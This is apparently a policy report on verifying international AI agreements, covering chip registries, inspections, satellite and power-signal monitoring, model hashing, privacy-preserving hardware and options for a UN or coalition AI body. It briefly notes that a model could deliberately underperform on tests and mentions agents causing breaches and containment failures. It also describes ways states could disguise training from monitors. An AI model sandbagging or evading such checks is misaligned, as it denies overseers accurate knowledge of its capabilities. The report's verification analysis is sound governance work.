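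Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites the same underlying study for a total below $1 million over several years. The method looks cheap by either estimate, but nobody has yet tested it at full scale against a state trying to deceive the verifier.

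Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs almost no new technology. An inspectorate would pick chips from the registry at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby office. If 5% of a site's chips had gone elsewhere, a request for 60 chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% had gone, the inspectorate would need to request about 300 for the same chance of detection. Data centres replace faulty chips anyway, so the burden on owners would be small. Avellar and Grunewald would use US embassies as collection points. A UN body could use its own offices, but it would need staff there who can recognise a fake chip.

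The United States may soon require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which includes this requirement, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. However, Eastland reports that Nvidia has since decided to require foreign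 companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. If Foster is right, Nvidia could have answered a technical question that legislators spent months debating.

The location data will go to the US government, and other governments will see them only if it agrees. The act covers only chips sent abroad, but most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States. An international registry would have to include the chips there too.

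### Visiting known sites and looking for hidden ones

Inspectors at a data centre would compare the number of chips and a sample of serial numbers with the registry, and check that the machines work. They could then leave cameras to show whether anyone removes equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that states could begin such inspections immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

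Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by switching on a random sample of machines and having each chip prove its identity electronically.

Inspections also take a lot of staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the US agency that enforces export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still need private auditors to check chips properly. A UN inspectorate with a much smaller budget would have to concentrate on the largest sites and visit others at random.

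Satellite images can help find undeclared sites without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and usually needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of that size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but the result makes physical sense, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

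This limit becomes more serious as training gets more efficient. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. If efficiency triples each year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 321 days by starting two years from now. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing the strictest proposal Koopmanschap and Barten examined, which would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100 chips.

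Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and only the host state can make utilities hand over the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds are lowered. Even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a state concealed them.

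Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centers, partly because several sites can train one model together. Ansari reports that small firms have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and it isn't clear that the method can work at that scale. But a treaty that counted only large data centers would give developers a reason to improve the method.

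### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't tell an inspector whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference). Power use can help distinguish the two. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before.

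The probe has an advantage over a chip's own power readings, which the site's owner could falsify because it controls the reporting software. But someone has to install and guard the probe, probably with inspectors on site much of the time. The experiment also covered only one chip running fairly small models, a much smaller setup than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

At 97% accuracy, software that monitors a chip continuously would also misjudge about 500 of the 17,280 five-second readings it takes each day. Averaging the readings would remove random errors, but not errors that arise because a legitimate task looks like training. Inspectors would need a way to resolve such cases without seeing customers' data.

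Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. Detection remained above 98% for three of them, even when the software had not seen the particular disguise before. For the hardest one, it fell to between 48% and 88% until they added a rule aimed at it. A determined state would look for a disguise that the researchers hadn't thought of. But all four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%. Slowed by that much, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take 40 to 94 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

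Another approach is to limit the speed of the data links between groups of chips. The links would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the chips to train a large model together. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a treaty body impose such limits. The limits would need little new technology, but they will become less effective if developers learn to train models with less communication between chips.

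Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences. If a 10^26-operation run had 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would take about 17 days on 1,000 chips and have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 5% of the intervals. But the inspectors would be handling the developer's weights and data, so they would need a shared facility with a building and machines that both sides trust, and none exists.

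Inspectors cannot find an undeclared training run by repeating a declared one. They need to account for the time of every chip, which is hardest at large sites, even though those sites are the easiest to find. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so a secret run of that size would use only 8% of them. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the site's computing, or more than 97% a year later if efficiency tripled. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same run would use 79% of the year's capacity and would be much harder to hide.

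### Matching the tested model to the released one

Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the hash. Testers would record the hash of the model they examined. The machines that serve customers would then report the hash of the model they were running, which should match the recorded one. The overseer wouldn't need a copy of the weights.

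The check is only as trustworthy as the machine that reports the hash. Some AI chips already have a protected area that can sign the report without giving the site's owner a chance to alter it. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this check to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. An inspector could instead compute the hash on site, but only for machines they were allowed to see.

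Developers also update models often, and each update changes the hash. If every change required a new test lasting 20 business days, a model updated monthly would be in testing almost constantly. The rule would have to specify which changes are small enough that they don't need a new test. Even a matching hash doesn't prove that the model will behave as it did for the testers, because the developer may have connected it to new tools or removed a filter.

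### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Suppose 50 people know about a violation, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With ten people, it falls to 18%. These figures hold only if people decide independently, which is doubtful in a country where the security services watch them all.

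Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as simple and fairly ready to use, but they can't say how well either would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. Interviewers can ask several employees the same questions and compare the answers. They would need the state's permission to meet staff in private, and if the state refused, they would at least know where to look next.

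The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The reports would go to the export-control agency, which would have to start investigating credible ones within 60 days. A UN body could set up a secure way to receive reports, but it has no fines to share and can't protect people from their own governments. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison unless national law allowed it, so an AI agreement would need to require states to legalize such disclosures.

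### Are chips like plutonium?

Many sceptics think AI is too unlike nuclear material for verification to work. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verification was technically almost impossible. He pointed to the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users and the mixture of civilian and military uses. He offered no technical analysis, but these objections are common.

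| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs a reactor and a separation plant | Needs one of a few advanced factories | Anyone with access can copy them |
| Detecting them from outside | Radiation, at close range | Power and cooling, at large sites | Almost nothing to detect |
| Peaceful uses | Few | Very many | Very many |
| How the danger changes | 8 kg remains enough for a bomb | The same chips can train more capable models each year | Developers can improve them after training |

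As sceptics argue, no accounting system could show that a state had given a model's weights to an ally or that a criminal had stolen them, because copying weights leaves the original in place.

Chips are different because nobody can copy one without an advanced factory. In one respect they are easier to account for than plutonium, because a data centre either has a particular chip or doesn't, so there is no measurement error. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting for similar reasons. The comparison depends on chip manufacturing staying concentrated, and China is spending heavily to build its own industry.

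The IAEA and the OPCW both inspect industries that are overwhelmingly peaceful, so civilian use is a weaker objection than it sounds. The changing threshold is the more serious difference. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since the 1940s, but researchers reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model every year. An AI inspectorate would therefore need the authority to change its thresholds and methods much more often than the IAEA does.

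Counting chips could give states reasonable confidence, at least for some years, that nobody is training a very large new model in secret, but it could not control a model that already exists.

### What privacy-preserving hardware would change

Most of the checks above require someone to give an outsider access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that would reduce this need. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations" without revealing the exact number, the training data or the model's weights. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key needed to sign statements.

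An overseer with such hardware could check the size of a training run without relying on the developer's claims or waiting for permission to read its records. The developer would have less reason to refuse inspection, because the inspectors wouldn't see its secrets. The same device could confirm that a site was running the tested model, and could perhaps run an agreed test without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer.

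The overseer would still depend partly on firms. Chip makers would have to build the devices and data centres would have to install them, and neither will do so on a large scale unless a law or a major customer demands it. The overseer would also still need a registry and occasional visits to check that the device covered every chip in a cluster.

The technology remains largely unproven. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still listed the technology among ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

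Nobody has shown that an enclosure can resist a state that owns thousands of them and has its own chip laboratories. Ansari argues that an enclosure needn't be impossible to open if opening it leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, much as breaking an IAEA seal does. Attacking chips one by one would also be slow and expensive. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory is a greater worry because it would affect every device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the full design so that any state could examine it, but each state would also need to check that the factory had followed the design.

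Better hardware wouldn't fix weak tests, because a device can prove that a model got a certain score but can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed.

Monitoring also raises a political difficulty, because a processor that can monitor a chip can also stop it from working. Petrie and colleagues describe optional rules that would do this, but few governments would accept chips that a foreign power could switch off. Designers could leave out the off switch so that the device only reports, or require several governments to agree before it acts. A device that only reports would probably be easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept, though each would still want proof that it had no off switch.

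Time may be the hardest constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would by then need about 2 × 10^23 or fewer, which 1,000 of today's chips could perform in about six days.

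## Choosing what an international AI body should do

An international AI body could do anything from summarising research to inspecting data centres, and governments disagree about which they want. At the General Assembly in September 2026, almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI, according to [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Their proposals included global principles, a UN convention, mandatory testing and a new institution. These need very different amounts of information, and firms and their home states can withhold most of it.

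The table orders eight functions roughly from the least to the most demanding. The staff figures are rough estimates, scaled from existing bodies.

| Function | Minimum information | Minimum staff | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing published evidence | Public research, test results and incident accounts | About 20, plus unpaid experts | Nobody, once it is public |
| Convening states | Governments' and firms' own positions | 10 to 20 | Any government or firm that stays away |
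| Incident registry | Reports from developers, victims or regulators | 15 to 25, including security investigators | Developers, victims and home states |
| Setting test standards | Testers' methods and their record of failed tests | 20 to 30, at least half with testing experience | Developers and national AI institutes |
| Accrediting evaluators | Evaluators' methods, finances and results on trial models | 20 to 30 | Evaluators, who then get no accreditation |
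| Reviewing national regulators | Laws, staffing and a sample of case files | 30 to 50 | The state under review |
| Testing models | The model, time with it and a version without safeguards | 40 or more | The developer and its home state, except for open-weight models |
| Inspecting sites | Chip records, entry to sites and computer logs | Several hundred | The site's owner and host state |

### Science, meetings and incident reports

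A scientific panel can keep working after almost any refusal to share information. If developers stop publishing test results, the panel can still report which questions it can't answer and which firms hold the answers. It is becoming a formality if it lists the same gaps every year without naming those firms, or if most of its evidence about a model comes from the model's developer.

Convening suffers more when a major power stays away, but the remaining states can still agree on vocabulary. If one government counts every blocked hacking attempt as an incident and another counts only attacks that cause damage, nobody can compare their figures. Guterres asked in Barbados for common terminology and comparable assessments, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A conference has lost its purpose if the chairs could have written the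 closing summary beforehand, or if no government changes a law or practice afterwards.

An incident registry can begin without developers' help. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already collects AI incidents from news reports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses OECD data to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Some of that rise must reflect greater press interest in AI, and the method misses incidents that journalists don't hear about.

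With a second source of reports, a registry can estimate how many incidents it is missing, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, victims report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total would be about 60. The registry has 40 different incidents, so about 20 would be missing. The true number is probably higher, because developers have more reason to report an incident when a victim is likely to reveal it anyway.

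Near misses have no victims, so the registry would need developers or their staff to report them voluntarily. In US aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. An AI registry could copy this if developers' home states promised similar leniency. Giving the office that runs the registry the power to punish developers would be a poor idea. If the registry contains only incidents the press has already covered, and no near misses, it isn't working.

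### Standards, evaluators and regulators

A test standard would specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, how testers score cheating and what they must disclose. METR's three time-horizon estimates for one model show why governments need to settle such questions in advance. To write a good standard, the staff need to know how earlier tests went wrong. If developers and national institutes do not share this information, the staff can still work out test methods on open-weight models.

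International standards often take about three years to write, while test tasks for frontier models can become useless in months. A testing standard should therefore set the procedure and let testers choose the tasks. If every developer already complies when the body adopts the standard, it has probably changed nothing.

[Re]Group Playbook points out that nobody evaluates the evaluators, a problem that accreditation addresses. Companies that want to audit models have no globally recognised benchmark to audit against. An international body could test auditors without any developer's help by training a hidden fault into each of ten open-weight models and asking applicants to find the faults. With a pass mark of eight, an auditor who finds faults 90% of the time would pass about 93% of the time, and one who finds half would pass about 5% of the time.

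Developers could still refuse access to an accredited evaluator or hire the most lenient one. The body could prevent lenient choices by assigning evaluators itself, if developers or their home states agreed. Accreditation means little if no applicant ever fails, and a body funded by applicants' fees has a reason to pass them.

A body that reviews national regulators would examine how each government oversees AI and leave the oversight of developers to that government, as ICAO does in aviation. Few governments have an AI regulator to review yet. If a state refuses to open its files, reviewers can still read its laws, count its published technical posts and report the refusal. Reviewers should ask for a case in which the regulator made a developer change something. It is a bad sign if scores rise with each new law even though no reviewer has read a case file.

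### Testing and inspection

If a developer refuses access to an unreleased model, a testing team can still test open-weight models and buy access to the public version of a closed one. Testing the public version shows what ordinary users encounter, but not what the model could do without its safeguards. The team's work has become ceremonial if the team always gets models after release, or if its results never delay a release or change a safeguard.

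If a state turns inspectors away, they can still look for large data centres on satellite images and make the refusal public. They should be just as concerned about a state that admits them but chooses the sites and sets the dates months in advance.

### What the current proposals could achieve

Guterres's Barbados call covers most of these functions. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that he called for shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for every country to apply them.

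The best argument for the call holds even if the United States never takes part. Most countries have no frontier developer, but their banks and hospitals use frontier models, so these countries need to test the models in local languages and respond to incidents. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Common methods and training would help to close that gap.

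Independent oversight of closed frontier models, by contrast, would need permission from developers and their home states. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The hosts' closing declaration contained no firm funding pledges and named no donors for a proposed AI fund of about $3 billion. Guterres gave states a year to develop the framework, but according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he also described his call as one to "begin discussions", which states could do in a few meetings. He will have left office by the time the year is up.

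Two speakers in Barbados suggested a way to put pressure on developers without help from their home states. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that, as a condition of sale, a buyer should be able to shut off a model in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to limit market access to developers that accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and can't impose terms on OpenAI by itself, but fifty governments using the same purchase contract might get prompt incident notices and a summary of test results. Writing that contract would be a good early task for a UN body.

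The scientists' letter of October 2026 is narrower and more practical. Its 463 signatories, from 34 countries, want developers to start by air gapping models that can carry out cyberattacks (cutting them off from outside networks). According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they also want an international body to write standards for connecting such models more safely and to record containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually publish them.

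The letter's great advantage is that people who disagree about AI's long-term dangers can support it. Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Containment standards are a sensible response to bad engineering as well as to long-term dangers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient for dealing with rogue systems, but the Act doesn't cover most research inside a firm before a model reaches the market, and much of the summer's trouble began during such research.

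China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers developing countries things they have asked for. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Russia, founded the organisation in July 2026. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

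The organisation sits outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). For now it is suited to convening and training. Its reported aims do not include testing Chinese models or inspecting Chinese data centres. China could change that by letting testers from Brazil and Indonesia examine unreleased models in Hangzhou, which would give foreign governments access that the US government has given only to close allies. The organisation would contribute little to oversight if it published guidance for years without ever reporting a fault in a Chinese model.

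Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree common principles in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised "a single set of global principles and standards", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups wrote principles that each country then put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. The G20 is fairly small but includes the two main home states, and it indirectly represents about half of the UN's members through the African Union and the EU.

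The 2008 precedent is less encouraging for AI. Banks were failing in several member countries at once, so each government wanted the others to regulate, whereas Trump has said at the UN that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. According to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, British officials have also told AI leaders that Britain expects "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Other states won't necessarily get the same access.

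The G20 has no permanent staff, so another body would have to check whether members follow the principles. After 2008 it gave this kind of work to the Financial Stability Board, which reviews how members apply financial rules. Without a similar arrangement, the principles would probably be so broad that every member could claim to already follow them.

A network of national AI institutes can use the testers its members already have. Ten members launched the current one in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since dropped "safety" from its name and emphasised measurement. The network has no treaty and no power over developers, but its members can compare methods within weeks.

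Members can't easily share their most valuable findings, because their agreements with developers often require confidentiality. The American request that developers withhold models from Britain showed how quickly a developer's home state can interrupt access, even for a close partner. The network can continue its joint exercises on open-weight models, and it could invite Chinese and Indian institutes to join them without revealing anything secret. It would be failing if it only tested models that had been public for months.

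The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building such systems. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22, so the model in the invented 10^26 rule would be illegal whatever its test results.

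The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the prohibited level. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to larger groups, at least at first. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the two governments would also use their own intelligence services.

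People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have good reason to accept even a very intrusive treaty. The proposed governance is also realistic, because the two leading states would run the executive council and neither would have to trust a UN official's word about the other. The researchers admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaks and forgo useful technology, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient today, which seems too confident while investigators can't account for about a million existing chips. If either government withdrew, the technical body would keep some satellite images and trade records but lose its main purpose.

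### Legitimacy, speed and secrecy

Supporters of a strong UN body start with the people AI affects. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African and other developing countries mostly use frontier models rather than build them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because everyone has a seat there. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

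Some supporters want the UN to go as far on AI as it does on weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, point to nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that governments have managed before. A candidate to succeed Guterres has also called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

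People who prefer coalitions think this would take too long. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments act quickly when they concentrate on a problem and build a body for it. Her examples include the International Energy Agency, created after the 1970s oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force published its first 40 recommendations within a year. The UN, by contrast, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, and shortly before the Barbados summit, negotiators extended the talks until 2028.

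Small size explains only part of that difference. The founders of the task force included the states with the largest banking systems, and they wanted it to exist. An AI coalition without the United States or China could move quickly, but it would have just as little access to information. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, governments should write standards and reporting forms now, so that they don't have to invent them during the crisis.

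A third group would limit the UN to science and dialogue. Its most powerful member is the US government, which objects to a larger role on the grounds of sovereignty and competence that Kratsios gave the Security Council. A friendlier argument for the same limit is that rich and poor countries see different dangers in AI, and a UN that tried to inspect firms before resolving that disagreement could lose the cooperation its scientific work needs. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that critics often call the UN reactive because it needs enough agreement among its members before it can address an issue. In 2024 the UN's own advisory body proposed a modest set of institutions, which the United Nations described at the time as including an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office.

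The need for secrecy is the best argument for keeping some work away from large bodies. If each person with access to a secret had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak would be about 10% for a team of 20 and about 63% for a group of 200. But a universal organisation doesn't have to show everything to every member. States could give access to a model to a small, vetted UN team that would report only an agreed set of results to the other members.

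Coalitions have the opposite difficulty, because excluded states have to take their results on trust. Suppose US and British testers announce that a new American model can't attack a power grid. Officials in Pakistan or Brazil may reasonably suspect that the testers missed something, or that they kept what they found for their own intelligence services.

Letting excluded states contribute tests would help. Kenya could send the testers a sealed set of mobile-money scams in Swahili and ask them to run it on both the secret model and an open-weight one. Kenya could then repeat the open-weight test itself. If its results differed too much from the testers' results, Kenya would know that the testers were careless or dishonest. If they matched, Kenya would have some reason to believe the secret model's result, though the testers could still lie about that one alone. The developer would have to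 agree not to keep a copy of the questions.

### Private money and dependence on the firms

Some critics think the UN is strengthening the companies it should be watching. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) notes that the Panel's first report warns about the power of a few firms while supporting the rapid spread of AI in poorer countries. That spread requires private investment. A country may own its data centres and still depend on Nvidia chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models.

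McNeil extends the argument to the proposed Global Fund for AI, which would help poorer countries get computing power and expertise. He argues that if technology companies donate much of this, recipients will learn to use those companies' products and find it hard to switch. He attributes the fund to the Panel, but the Secretary-General's earlier advisory body proposed it in 2024. The Panel can't distribute money or recommend policies, so the criticism applies better to the UN's wider development programme than to the Panel's science.

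The Panel doesn't appear to have replied directly. Four days before McNeil's article, Guterres said that developing countries should have the tools to build AI systems with their own data, languages and expertise, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). That is a partial answer, because a country that can adapt an open-weight model depends less on any single supplier, but it doesn't solve the shortage of chips. Mills cites a figure from the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill that researchers and developers in all of Africa share fewer than 1,000 AI processors. If the UN refused company money entirely, many countries would have to wait much longer for any computing power.

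Shared regional pools of processors would reduce the dependence. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed such pools, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies, Xinhua reports. One or two servers can run a large open-weight model, so a pool of 100 chips could test several at once. The pool's owners should prefer cash to free cloud credits, because they can spend cash with any supplier.

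Whatever states decide about development, they should keep money for oversight separate. Donating chips to a school in Ghana gains a developer some goodwill, but a developer that funds the UN's testing team could withdraw the money after a bad report.

Mail & Guardian reports that some political and technology leaders suspect leading firms of asking for regulation because it will burden smaller competitors. This could be true of a costly licence that every developer needs, but it is less plausible for duties that apply only to very large training runs or to firms with high revenue. A rule's supporters should be able to show that it costs the largest firms more than it costs newcomers.

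### Questions for judging a proposal

A reader with a new proposal could begin with six questions.

1. What decision will somebody make differently because the body exists?
2. Which facts does that decision need, and who holds them now?
3. What can the body still do if they refuse?
4. Who can check its results without its permission?
5. Who pays, and what happens if they stop?
6. What would show within two years that it has become a formality?

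The scientists' letter makes a good trial because it asks for two separate functions, an incident registry and containment standards.

The registry could change decisions. If OpenAI had sent the registry a provisional notice when it discovered the Medicare breach in August 2026, Australian officials could have searched their logs weeks earlier. Other developers could have checked whether their own agents had used the same method.

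Developers hold most of the facts about incidents, and victims hold some. The letter says developers must report, but an international body can't make them. Their home states would have to write the duty into law or let existing incident offices pass reports to the registry. Until they do, the registry can collect reports from victims, regulators and willing firms, and publish how many each developer has sent. A developer that runs thousands of agent tests and reports nothing for two years deserves more questions than one that reports ten incidents.

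Outsiders could check the published entries against victims' records and their own experiments. The letter's promise of "eventual" publication is too vague for this. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they reveal it. The registry could use the same limit and allow extensions for a stated reason.

A staff of 20 at $250,000 each, plus $1 million for secure systems and the UN's 13% charge, would cost about $6.8 million a year. A few governments could fund this several years in advance, without money from developers. They should review the registry after two years and close or redesign it if it has received no reports of near misses and has never issued a warning before the press reported the problem.

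The containment standards are a weaker candidate. A new international body could write them with help from security experts, and insurers or government buyers could require them. But someone would have to examine a developer's network to know whether it keeps a model off the internet. A national regulator or an embedded evaluator might get permission to do that, and the international body would then depend on what they were allowed to tell it.
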